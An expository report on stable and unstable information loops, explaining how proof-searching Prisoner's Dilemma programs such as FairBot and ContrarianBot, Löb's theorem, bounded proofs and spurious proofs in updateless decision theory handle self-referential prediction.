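# Stable and unstable information loops, and how proof search and reflective oracles handle them

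## What an information loop is, and when it has a consistent answer

An information loop is a situation in which an output depends, through predictions, on itself. The output may be a program's result, a machine's signal or a player's move in a game. Such loops matter in decision theory, game theory and computability theory, mostly because programs can inspect other programs and act on what those programs will do. Some loops, but not all, have at least one assignment of outputs that satisfies every rule in the loop at once. Two devices from the literature can handle loops with or without such an assignment. One is an agent that searches for formal proofs about another program, or about itself, and acts according to whether it finds one. The other is the reflective oracle, a hypothetical black box that answers questions, sometimes at random, about machines that themselves consult it.

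### A box that flashes the other colour

Suppose a box has a green light and a red light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) calls this a counterpredictive device and points out that one is easy to build. Any system that computes a function with two values will do, including a short program that takes a 0 or a 1 and returns the other digit.

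The box involves no randomness, so a bystander who sees the prediction go in knows which light will come on. Only the person making the prediction has a problem, because her prediction is the box's input. To get the colour right, she would first have to predict her own prediction and then revise her answer accordingly. Neither more knowledge of the past nor a faster computer would help her. Karl Popper made a similar point about classical physics in 1950, and Michael Scriven introduced counterpredictive behaviour in 1965 as a limit on prediction even in a deterministic world. In one of Scriven's versions, the device has the same information as the predictor and, instead of being given a prediction, simulates the predictor's calculation and acts against the result. Programs can do something close to this when they have each other's code.

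Ismael also gives a tighter loop with no box in it, in which someone asks a question-answering machine whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Whether the machine displays "yes" or "no", its answer is false. If the question ends in "yes" instead, either answer is true. The two questions have the same patterns as two old puzzle sentences, the liar ("this sentence is false") and the truth-teller ("this sentence is true").

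Philosophers of time travel also use the phrase "information loop". They mean one kind of causal loop, a chain of events in which each helps to cause the next and the last helps to cause the first (Rennick 2021, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*). The loops in this report need no backward causation. The prediction comes before the output, and the loop arises because the prediction is about that output.

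### Programs that read each other's code

In an open-source game, each player delegates the decision to a program that can read the other programs' source code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies the best-known case, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

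A program can also obtain its own source code by a technique called quining. The programmer writes a template of the program's text with one gap in it, stores that template inside the program, and adds an instruction to fill the gap with a quotation of the template. The filled template is the program's exact source. By Kleene's second recursion theorem, for anything a program can do with a piece of text, there is a program that does it with its own source. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) note in *Reflective Oracles* that the same technique can give two programs access to each other's source.

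Reading code does not by itself create a loop. CliqueBot, an early program for this game, cooperates exactly when the opponent's code is identical to its own. It compares two texts that existed before either program ran, so no output depends on a predicted output. But CliqueBot is brittle, because two CliqueBots that encode programs differently will defect against each other. Cruder text checks are common in practice. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many entries looked for a string of characters that meant "I will cooperate with you".

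The loop starts when a program conditions on what the other program will output. The obvious way for program A to find out what B will output is to run B on A's code. If B is built the same way, it runs A on B's code, that copy of A runs another copy of B, and no copy ever returns an answer. Programmers can design simulations to avoid this regress. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) proves that programs which simulate each other halt with probability 1 under certain conditions. The central condition is a finite counter that drops with every nested call. The innermost program then answers without running its opponent, so its answer doesn't depend on the opponent's output and the regress stops.

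A pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, by StrivingForLegibility (2024), *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, sorts such cases by the flow of information, whatever the clock says. Two decisions, A and B, can stand in four relationships:

- no information flows between them, which game theorists call simultaneous choice even if the players act an hour apart;
- B can condition on A;
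- A can condition on B;
- each can try to condition on the other.

The post calls the last of these a strategic time loop. It differs from a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Players in equilibrium would not want to switch if they learned the others' choices, but equilibrium doesn't require them to learn those choices. In a strategic time loop, the predicted choice is an input to the choice itself.

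StrivingForLegibility then divides these loops into stable and unstable ones. "My output is 0 if and only if my output is 1" is given as an unstable example because no values of the variables are consistent with it. The post doesn't define the terms further, but a little algebra makes the definition exact.

### Counting the consistent answers

Suppose a single program outputs 0 or 1 by applying a rule f to a prediction of its own output. If the prediction is correct, the input and output are the same value x, so x = f(x). A value that a function maps to itself is called a fixed point, and a consistent assignment is a fixed point of the loop's rules. With two possible values, there are only four possible rules.

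| Rule | Equation | Consistent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Always output 0 | x = 0 | 0 |
| Always output 1 | x = 1 | 1 |
| Copy the prediction (truth-teller) | x = x | 0 and 1 |
| Negate the prediction (liar) | x = 1 − x | none |

A loop is stable if it has at least one consistent assignment of definite outputs and unstable if it has none. The counterpredictive box, in the last row, is unstable. The truth-teller is stable, but its equation does not determine what the program will output, which is a separate problem for anyone who has to predict it. Barasz and colleagues raise both problems against an earlier proposal, which looked for fixed points among strategies that respond to each other's outputs. They object that in many interesting cases there are several fixed points, "or none at all", so the proposal is not an algorithm.

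Logicians write puzzle sentences as equations in the same way, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The translation drops the notion of truth and keeps only the pattern of dependence. *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* (2015) defends this by citing recent literature on the paradoxes that argues the essential content survives. In *Robert's theorem and graphs on complete lattices*, Gadouleau (2023) uses the equations to define a paradox as a system with no fixed point and a hypodox as a system with more than one.

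*Revisiting the Aerts-Broekaert-Smets quantum model of the liar paradox* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) compares three pairs of sentences. If each sentence calls the other true, the consistent assignments are both true and both false. If each calls the other false, one must be true and the other false, but either can be the true one. If the first calls the second false while the second calls the first true, no assignment is consistent. Anyone who tries to work out the values in this last case goes through all four combinations and returns to the start.

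Some loops are rings of programs in which each program receives a prediction of the next one's output and either copies or negates it. Substituting each program's equation into the one before it, all the way round, leaves a single equation for the first program. Two negations cancel, so if the number of negations is even, the equation reduces to x = x, and the ring has two consistent assignments, each the exact reverse of the other. If the number is odd, the equation reduces to x = 1 − x, and the ring has no consistent assignment. The ring's length and the positions of the negations make no difference. Exactly half of the ways to fill a ring with copiers and negators have an odd number of negators and are therefore unstable.

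Take three programs, A, B and C, where A negates B, B negates C, and C copies A. If A outputs 1, then C outputs 1, B outputs 0, and A outputs 1, which is consistent. If A outputs 0, then C outputs 0, B outputs 1, and A outputs 0, which is also consistent. The loop therefore has two consistent assignments, which are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) in the order A, B, C. Now let C negate A instead, so that the loop has three negations. If A outputs 1, then C outputs 0, B outputs 1, and A must output 0. If A outputs 0, the same steps force it to output 1, so this loop has no consistent assignment.

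*General Iteration graphs and Boolean automata circuits* (Noual, 2011) studies the same rings as models of gene regulation and counts how many elements violate their own rule under each assignment. In an unstable ring, which has an odd number of negations, that count is always odd, so at least one element always violates its rule. For three programs, six of the eight possible assignments break one rule and the other two break all three. Someone who announces an output for each program can therefore be right about at most two of them.

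Programs need not form a single ring, since one program may depend on predictions of several others. A finite system in which no chain of dependence leads back to its start has exactly one consistent assignment (Robert's theorem, which Gadouleau generalises). So with finitely many programs, there must be a loop for the system to have no consistent assignment, as with the liar, or more than one, as with the truth-teller. With infinitely many programs, neither problem requires a loop. In Yablo's paradox, for example, every sentence in an endless list is "all later sentences are false", and no assignment is consistent although no sentence refers back to itself. *Fixed points and connections between positive and negative cycles in Boolean networks* (Richard, 2015) restates a theorem of Julio Aracena that a system without odd cycles has at least one consistent assignment, and a system without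 even cycles has at most one. A system with an odd cycle can still have a consistent assignment. For example, a program that negates its own predicted output unless a second program outputs 1 has a consistent answer if the second program always outputs 1.

### Consistent does not mean attracting

An information loop is stable, as the term is used here, if it has a consistent assignment, whether or not any process would find it. In physics and economics, by contrast, a stable state is usually one to which a system returns after a disturbance. An answer is attracting if a step-by-step process of adjustment moves towards it and repelling if the process moves away. Whether an answer is attracting or repelling depends on the process as well as on the loop.

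Two programs that copy each other have two consistent assignments, (0, 0) and (1, 1), but whether they reach one can depend on the order of updating. If they start at (0, 1) and update simultaneously, they keep swapping values forever. If they update one at a time, they agree after one step. Noual finds that an even ring can cycle endlessly under every fixed order of updating except those that update one element at a time in sequence around the ring. But under any order, the number of broken rules can fall and never rises. Occasional irregularities in the order therefore almost always bring an even ring to rest at one of its two consistent assignments, while an odd ring never settles because it has no consistent assignment.

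### Why a halting oracle does not help

More computing power would not be enough to give a predictor in an unstable loop a consistent answer, even if the predictor had a halting oracle. A halting oracle is a black box that decides whether any ordinary program eventually halts, which Alan Turing proved no program can do for every program. The oracle can also be used to predict outputs. To learn whether program M outputs 1, we can write a second program that runs M and halts only if M outputs 1, then ask the oracle whether the second program halts.

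This stops working when the program under study also uses the oracle, because the oracle's guarantee covers only ordinary programs. Fallenstein and colleagues observe that players with halting oracles can predict ordinary machines but cannot in general predict each other. The guarantee can't be extended to every machine that consults the oracle. If the oracle gave definite and correct answers about all of them, a programmer could write a machine that asks the oracle whether the machine will output 1 and then does the opposite, which would make the oracle's answer wrong. This construction is called diagonalisation, and it has the same structure as the red and green box, with the oracle as the predictor. A more powerful oracle can cover machines that use the first oracle, but not machines that use the more powerful one.

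Ismael comes to the same conclusion in reply to the physicist Seth Lloyd, who had linked the sense of free will to the halting problem because people cannot compute in advance whether they will reach a decision. Ismael answers that solving the halting problem would make no difference, because the result would become another input to the decision. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, likewise held that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly from outside a game, but not while taking part in it.

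StrivingForLegibility concludes that any "crystal ball" pointed at an unstable loop must give an answer that is either wrong or uncorrelated with the truth. A predictor that always returns a definite 0 or 1 to the counterpredictive box will clearly be wrong. But the post doesn't prove the general claim, and its wording ignores predictors that return no answer. Proof-searching agents and reflective oracles both test the claim, because a proof search can fail to find a proof and a reflective oracle's answers can be random.

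## Two programs that cooperate if they can prove the other will

FairBot is a program for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. It searches for a formal proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's output depends on a prediction of the other's, so they form an information loop. The payoffs below come from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), with the row player's payoff first.

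| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each program copied a correct prediction of the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent, and nothing would favour either.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Vladimir Slepnev proved this in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues published the proof with his permission. Most people expect defection. Each FairBot needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches must fail. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either answered wrongly at first or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that around 95% of some 100 computer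 science graduate students and faculty predicted defection, even after five minutes of discussion.

### Löb's theorem

The proof rests on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, about what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. Take a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Sentences, programs and proofs are all finite strings, so numbers can encode them, and a sentence about numbers can express the claim that a certain proof exists. The notation □P ("box P") stands for the sentence "P is provable" in the chosen theory. Löb's theorem is then:

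If □P → P is provable, then P is provable.

Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic will accept the premise of Löb's theorem, that if P is provable then P is true, for any sentence P. But by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove this premise only for sentences that it can already prove. For example, let P be "0 = 1". A proof of □P → P would amount to a proof that "0 = 1" is not provable, and by Löb's theorem there would then be a proof of "0 = 1". So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

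For other sentences, there is a good reason why a proof would make them true. Critch and colleagues recall a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure whose success depends on the recipient's belief in it. Smullyan used Löb's theorem to argue that such a cure must work.

The proof of the theorem needs three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb Conditions:

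- Necessitation: if P is provable, then □P is provable too.
- Axiom K: if P → Q and P are both provable, so is Q. In symbols, □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- Axiom 4: □P → □□P, which is necessitation stated inside the theory.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. The diagonal lemma, which does for sentences what quining does for programs, supplies a sentence Ψ that is provably equivalent to □Ψ → P. In words, Ψ is "if this sentence is provable, then P". Now suppose that □P → P is provable, and reason inside the theory:

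1. Assume □Ψ. Since Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → P, axiom K gives □(□Ψ → P), and a second use of it gives □□Ψ → □P.
2. Axiom 4 turns □Ψ into □□Ψ, so □P follows.
3. From □P and the premise □P → P, we get P. The assumption □Ψ has led to P, so □Ψ → P is provable.
4. But □Ψ → P is equivalent to Ψ, so Ψ is provable.
5. By necessitation, □Ψ is provable. Together with step 3, this proves P.

Ψ refers to its own provability in a single step, so the argument doesn't need an endless chain of proofs about proofs.

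### Why both FairBots cooperate

Write a for "the first FairBot cooperates" and b for "the second FairBot cooperates". The two programs' rules are a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a. Anyone who reads the code can prove these equivalences in Peano arithmetic, and the rest follows in four steps:

1. If □a and □b both hold, then a and b both hold, by the two rules.
2. If "a and b" is provable, then a is provable and b is provable. In symbols, □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b).
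3. Combining these gives □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b).
4. By Löb's theorem, with "a and b" as P, the sentence "a and b" is provable.

Since there is a proof that each program cooperates, each search succeeds and both programs cooperate.

The rule a ↔ □b rules out mutual defection, which a ↔ b allowed. Both programs would defect only if there were no proof of cooperation, and Löb's theorem guarantees that there is one. Barasz and colleagues use a more general result from provability logic. If every reference to an output is inside a box, the equations have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. For example, x ↔ □x has only one solution, in which x is true, whereas the truth-teller's x = x allows x to be true or false. Searching for proofs therefore avoids the objection that Barasz and colleagues raise to looking for fixed points directly.

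The argument doesn't require the programs to be identical. Two FairBots written in different programming languages will cooperate, whereas two CliqueBots would defect. The FairBots can even search for proofs in different theories. One can use Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the other can use Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. These theories contradict each other, but the proof of cooperation uses only what they share.

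A variant of FairBot makes it much easier to see why exact copies cooperate. In the AXRP episode, Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between programs, describes a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against an exact copy, "I cooperate" and "my opponent cooperates" are equivalent, so the proof is trivial.

### Calculating the outcome rank by rank

The same method works for each pair of programs. It comes from provability logic, is based on Kripke semantics, and reduces the problem to filling in a table. Each sentence gets a truth value at rank 0, rank 1, rank 2 and so on. "And", "or" and "not" work as usual within a rank. A boxed sentence □P is true at rank n if P is true at every lower rank. Rank 0 has no lower ranks, so every boxed sentence is true there, including □(0 = 1).

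For two FairBots, the rules a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a give the following table.

| Rank | □b | a | □a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | true | true |
| every higher rank | true | true | true | true |

A sentence built from such rules is provable in Peano arithmetic exactly when it is true at every rank. The actual output is the value at which the sequence settles. A sequence can settle at true even though the sentence is not provable, because the low ranks describe hypothetical situations in which Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, or proves that it is. These situations are not the real one, but Peano arithmetic cannot rule them out, so whatever it proves must hold in them too.

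The table also shows why there is only one solution, because the rows above determine each new row. Löb's theorem can be proved here by induction on rank. Suppose □P → P is true at every rank. At rank 0, □P is automatically true, so P is true. That makes □P true at rank 1, so P is true there too, and so on up the ranks.

When FairBot plays DefectBot, a program that always defects, b is false at every rank. At rank 0, □b is still true, so FairBot's value is "cooperate". From rank 1 upwards, □b is false and the value is "defect", so the sequence settles on defection. More generally, if Peano arithmetic proves only true sentences, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This is because it cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates.

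Against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, FairBot cooperates and earns 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect and design PrudentBot to avoid it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, this time in the stronger theory PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

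PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because its values are "cooperate" at ranks 0 and 1 and "defect" from rank 2 upwards. It cooperates with FairBot and with another PrudentBot because its value against each is "cooperate" at every rank. It cooperates with either only because it uses the stronger theory for one of its checks. FairBot defects against DefectBot, but Peano arithmetic alone cannot prove this because FairBot's value there is "cooperate" at rank 0. If PrudentBot made both checks in Peano arithmetic, its value against FairBot would be "defect" from rank 1 upwards, and it would fail to cooperate with itself for the same reason.

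The calculation takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the rules. As the ranks rise, a boxed sentence can change only once, from true to false, because a single failure at a lower rank makes it false at every rank above. The outputs at each rank depend only on the boxed sentences there, so once two neighbouring ranks agree on all of those, nothing changes again. If the rules contain m boxed sentences, counting those in the rules of any simpler programs they mention, the values settle by rank m. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues), a workshop version of the 2014 paper, describes a Haskell program that calculates these outcomes without searching for proofs. According to Critch and colleagues, the program is efficient enough for tournaments between dozens of agents.

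### RaifBot: the same theorem, the worse outcome

RaifBot is FairBot with the two actions swapped. It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues study a version with a limit on proof length, which they call CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"). They call the corresponding version of FairBot DUPOC.

RaifBot defects against itself, although it seems the kinder of the two programs. It cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, so it never exploits anyone. If a and b now stand for "the first RaifBot defects" and "the second RaifBot defects", the rules are again a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, so the table above still applies. Both sentences are true at every rank, so both searches succeed and each player gets 1 instead of 2.

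Oesterheld points out that a program which outputs A if it can prove that its opponent outputs A, and B otherwise, will output A against itself, whichever action A stands for. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) turn this symmetry into a theorem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They construct a proof system in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The payoffs make no difference, because they appear in neither the programs nor the proofs.

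So when both programs in a copying loop search for a proof of the same output, the search makes that output happen. The programmer chooses between the two consistent assignments by deciding which sentence the program tries to prove. Critch and colleagues see a possible parallel in human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate only because they do not understand each other well enough to predict defection. If they become more transparent, a prediction of defection could be self-fulfilling.

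When FairBot plays RaifBot, the programs search for proofs of different outputs. Each still tries to match the other, so the loop has the same two consistent assignments, but the table is different.

| Rank | FairBot | RaifBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperate | defect |
| 1 | defect | cooperate |
| every higher rank | defect | cooperate |

Both searches fail, so FairBot defects and RaifBot cooperates by default. This outcome matches neither of the consistent assignments, so a stable loop does not guarantee that proof-searching agents will find a consistent answer. FairBot cannot prove that RaifBot cooperates, because RaifBot does so only because its own search fails. Proving that a search for some sentence fails means proving that the theory has no proof of that sentence. An inconsistent theory would prove everything, so such a proof would also establish the theory's consistency.

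Critch and colleagues conjectured this outcome for the versions with limited proof length, and Duclaux and colleagues proved it for their proof system. Their symmetry theorem implies that the two programs must play opposite actions. Since FairBot is unexploitable, it defects and the other program cooperates.

### Why two FairBots are in equilibrium

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, since either player could defect and get 3 instead of 2. But players who submit programs are playing a different game, in which each player's move is the program they submit. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this second game, a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

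Two FairBots meet this condition. Suppose one player replaces FairBot with another program. If the new program defects against the remaining FairBot, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, so the player who switched gets 1. If the new program cooperates, that player gets 2 if FairBot can prove it and 0 if it can't. No replacement earns more than 2. Some, such as CooperateBot, earn exactly 2, so in this equilibrium either player could switch from FairBot to one of these programs and do equally well.

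A pair of RaifBots is not a program equilibrium, because either player could get 3 instead of 1 by switching to FairBot, which defects while RaifBot cooperates. Two DefectBots are an equilibrium, however, so access to source code makes cooperation possible but not the only stable result.

Critch describes a version of the game that makes the equilibrium look odd. Two FairBots run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither program could do better by printing "defect", even though neither printout can affect the other, because FairBot's search fails against any program that prints "defect" against it. Each FairBot's answer depends on the other program's source code, which it read before either answer appeared.

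Duclaux and colleagues remove that dependence by supposing that each player can always swap their program for one that plays a different action but looks the same to the opponent. They show that program equilibria then lead only to the Nash equilibria of the original game, as long as the players do not randomise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection. They also simulated intermediate cases, in which programs receive a signal that gives only partial information about their opponents. Some of these programs cooperated only if they assigned at least 80% probability to facing an opponent with which they would cooperate under full information. In one series of simulations with these programs, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. When it removed 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every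 simulated population reached it.

### What survives when proofs have limited length

FairBot as described so far cannot run on a real computer. To defect, it would have to establish that no proof of any length exists, and a search through all proofs would never end. A practical version, FairBot_k, checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if none proves that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs defect when k is too small for them to find a proof, but Critch showed that they cooperate when k is large.

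Löb's theorem doesn't automatically carry over to proofs of limited length, because each step of its proof uses up characters. Write □_k P for "P has a proof of at most k characters". Axiom 4, for example, needs a higher limit, since a proof that another proof exists may be longer than the original. Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on the limit k. Suppose it is provable that, for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), where f(k) is the length allowed. Then, for some threshold, it is provable that p(k) holds for every k above it. The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than the number of characters needed to verify, inside the theory, proofs whose length is proportional to the logarithm of k.

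The logarithm appears because Critch proves the key step for all large k at once. He constructs a self-referring formula Ψ(k), the counterpart of Ψ above, and proves that it holds for every sufficiently large k. That general proof has a fixed length. A proof for a particular k adds only a few lines that mention k, and writing k in binary takes about log k characters. For large enough k, the whole proof fits within the limit, and the rest of Löb's argument works. For two copies of FairBot_k, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate.

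The two programs can have different code and different limits, as long as both limits exceed a certain threshold. Critch proves that any two programs will cooperate with each other if both satisfy a fairness condition, which is roughly that a program cooperates whenever there is a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will.

Critch and colleagues assumed that the work needed to check a proof inside the theory grows in proportion to the proof's length. For a specific proof system, Duclaux and colleagues replaced that assumption with a weaker polynomial bound, which they proved, and they checked the entire argument in the proof assistant Lean. They proved that a threshold for k exists but did not calculate it.

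Running time is a separate difficulty, because trying strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Löb's argument does not depend on the order of the search, however, and Critch and colleagues point out that two FairBots that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. They expect practical versions to need heuristic search. Oesterheld raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can prove things about many of the programs in practical use.

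PrudentBot is harder to adapt to limited proofs than FairBot because it has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. When the opponent also searches for proofs, PrudentBot has to prove that a search fails. The unlimited PrudentBot uses the stronger theory PA+1 for this, but Duclaux and colleagues explain that a version with limited proofs can only use a larger limit instead. They studied a PrudentBot that uses the same limit k for both of its searches. Whether two copies cooperate or defect depends on whether certain proofs that a search fails fit within k characters. If they do, the theory can also prove, in about k characters, that it has no contradiction of length about k. Whether such short consistency proofs exist is an open problem.

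## A program that does the opposite of what it can prove

ContrarianBot searches for a formal proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it defects, and otherwise it cooperates. Suppose it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Both copies have the same code and the same input, so they must make the same move, and one sentence c, "ContrarianBot cooperates with itself", covers both. The program's rule is then:

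c ↔ ¬□c

ContrarianBot cooperates with itself exactly when there is no proof that it does. If the rule depended on the copy's actual move instead of a proof, it would be c ↔ ¬c, the liar's equation, which has no solution.

The rule with the box does have one. If there were a proof of c, the search would find it, ContrarianBot would defect, and c would be false, so the theory would have proved a false sentence. A sound theory proves only true sentences, so it contains no proof of c. The search therefore fails and ContrarianBot cooperates. This makes c, "ContrarianBot cooperates with itself", true, but the theory ContrarianBot uses cannot prove it.

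This version of ContrarianBot needs a halting oracle, because to cooperate it must establish that no proof of any length exists. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains why the rule above still describes such a program. A sentence of arithmetic can express that a program with a halting oracle returns a certain output, so Peano arithmetic can prove the equivalence from the program's code. Since c appears only inside a box on the right-hand side, the uniqueness result that Barasz and colleagues use implies that the rule has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence.

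### Why the ranks settle and a simulation does not

The rank calculation from the previous section finds that solution. For comparison, another program simulates its copy and does the opposite of the result. A counter limits how deep the simulations go, and the innermost copy defects without simulating anything.

| Rank or depth | □c | c by proof search | c by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | false |
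| 1 | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | true | true |
| higher | false | true | keeps alternating |

The simulation at each depth uses only the result from one level down, so its answer reverses with each added level. Its output depends on whether the depth limit is even or odd, and without a limit it never returns an answer. The truth of a boxed sentence at a given rank depends on every lower rank. Since c is false at rank 0, □c is false at every rank from 1 upwards, so c is true at all of those ranks. The false value at rank 0 is also why c is not provable.

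A version of ContrarianBot that can run on a real computer checks only proofs of up to k characters. If the program found a proof that it cooperates, it would defect. Tracing the program's run would then give a proof that it defects, so the theory would be inconsistent. Therefore, if the theory is consistent, the search fails and the program cooperates. The theory can prove this by tracing the entire failed search, but every such proof is longer than k characters. Without the limit, the theory can never prove that the program cooperates.

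### ContrarianBot as a Gödel sentence

Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem in 1931 using a sentence that is provably equivalent to the claim that it cannot be proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that such a sentence is unprovable in the theory, but someone reasoning outside the theory can see that it is true. The sentence c is a Gödel sentence about a program's output.

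The argument that ContrarianBot cooperates assumed that the theory is sound, but the theory only needs to be consistent. If it proved c, it would also prove □c, because the proof can be checked within the theory. It would then prove ¬c from □c and the program's rule, so it would be inconsistent.

Soundness matters for a different question, whether the theory might prove that ContrarianBot defects. For example, the theory could be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This theory is consistent if Peano arithmetic is, but it proves that every sentence, including c, has a proof, and so it proves that ContrarianBot defects. A ContrarianBot that uses this theory still cooperates, because there is no proof of c to find. *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* gives the exact condition: a theory can disprove its Gödel sentence only if it is ω-inconsistent. Such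 a theory proves that some number has a property, but also proves of each particular number that it lacks the property. Here the property is "encodes a proof of c".

If the theory is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including c, so the search finds a proof and ContrarianBot defects.

So ContrarianBot cooperates with itself if and only if its theory is consistent. Peano arithmetic can prove this equivalence, c ↔ ¬□(0 = 1). The rank table confirms it, because □(0 = 1) is true only at rank 0, so ¬□(0 = 1) is false there and true at every higher rank. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* derives the result the same way. Since a consistent theory cannot prove c, this gives another proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

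PA+1 proves c immediately, because it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Anyone who reasons in PA+1 can therefore predict a ContrarianBot that searches in Peano arithmetic, just as a bystander can predict the red and green box. But they can't use PA+1 to predict a ContrarianBot that searches in PA+1, and the same is true of every stronger theory of this kind.

### In what sense proof search handles the loop

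ContrarianBot returns a definite output without contradiction because the output depends on what is provable, not on what is true. In that sense, proof search handles the unstable loop, but it does not find a consistent answer to the original loop, which has none. ContrarianBot was supposed to do the opposite of its opponent, but when it plays against itself, both copies make the same move.

The output comes from the default branch, the instruction for what to do when the search fails. A mirror image of ContrarianBot would search for a proof that its opponent defects, cooperate if it found one, and otherwise defect. It is also meant to do the opposite of its opponent, but against itself its search fails for the same reason, and it defects. So the programmer's choice of default, not the loop, determines the output.

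Two ContrarianBots written in different programming languages show that the outcome depends little on whether the original loop is stable. Their source code differs, so their moves could differ too. The loop between them has two negations and therefore two consistent assignments, in each of which one program cooperates and the other defects. But the rank calculation gives both programs the sequence false, true, true, and so on, so both cooperate.

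In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ContrarianBots get 2 each, as much as two FairBots, but they are not in equilibrium because either player could switch to DefectBot and get 3. ContrarianBot cooperates with DefectBot, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and gets 0. It also gets 0 against FairBot, because it cooperates while FairBot defects. FairBot's value is "cooperate" at rank 0 and "defect" from rank 1 on, while ContrarianBot's is "defect" at ranks 0 and 1 and "cooperate" from rank 2 on.

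ContrarianBot also gives a counterexample to the claim that a predictor facing an unstable loop must be either wrong or uncorrelated with the truth. A search for proofs in Peano arithmetic gives no answer about c, so it is neither wrong nor random. A reflective oracle must answer, and it answers at random for a machine with the same pattern.

### Proofs that make an agent take the smaller bill

Some designers working on updateless decision theory (UDT) have wanted an agent that cannot predict its own action, though this may seem like a defect. In UDT, an agent compares what would follow if its own algorithm produced one output or another. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes a version in which the agent is part of a larger program, the universe, and has the source code of both. For each action, the agent looks for a proof that "if the agent takes this action, the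 universe returns a utility of u". It then takes the action with the highest utility.

In formal logic, an "if ... then" sentence is true whenever the "if" part is false. So if the theory proves that the agent will not take some action, it can also prove that the action would lead to any payoff at all.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the problem with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to a better payoff than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10 by default. If the search is long enough, the agent finds such a proof and takes the $5.

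Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0". If P is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets 5, and the second half is true because the agent does not take the $10. The theory can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. This spurious proof contains no error, but P is true only because the agent acts on the proof. As with two RaifBots, the loop is stable and the search leads to the worse of two consistent answers.

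An agent could instead search for proofs from shortest to longest and accept the first one it finds about each action. It would take the $10 in this example, because the true payoffs are easy to prove. But *Embedded Agency* warns that spurious proofs can also be short, and that they do not get much longer when the universe becomes harder to compute.

Checking that proofs are valid does not protect the agent either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from a separate program and acts on it only if it is valid. Action 1 yields 5 and the alternative yields 10. The program searches for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that anything else yields at most 5. By the same Löbian argument, it finds one, and the agent takes action 1.

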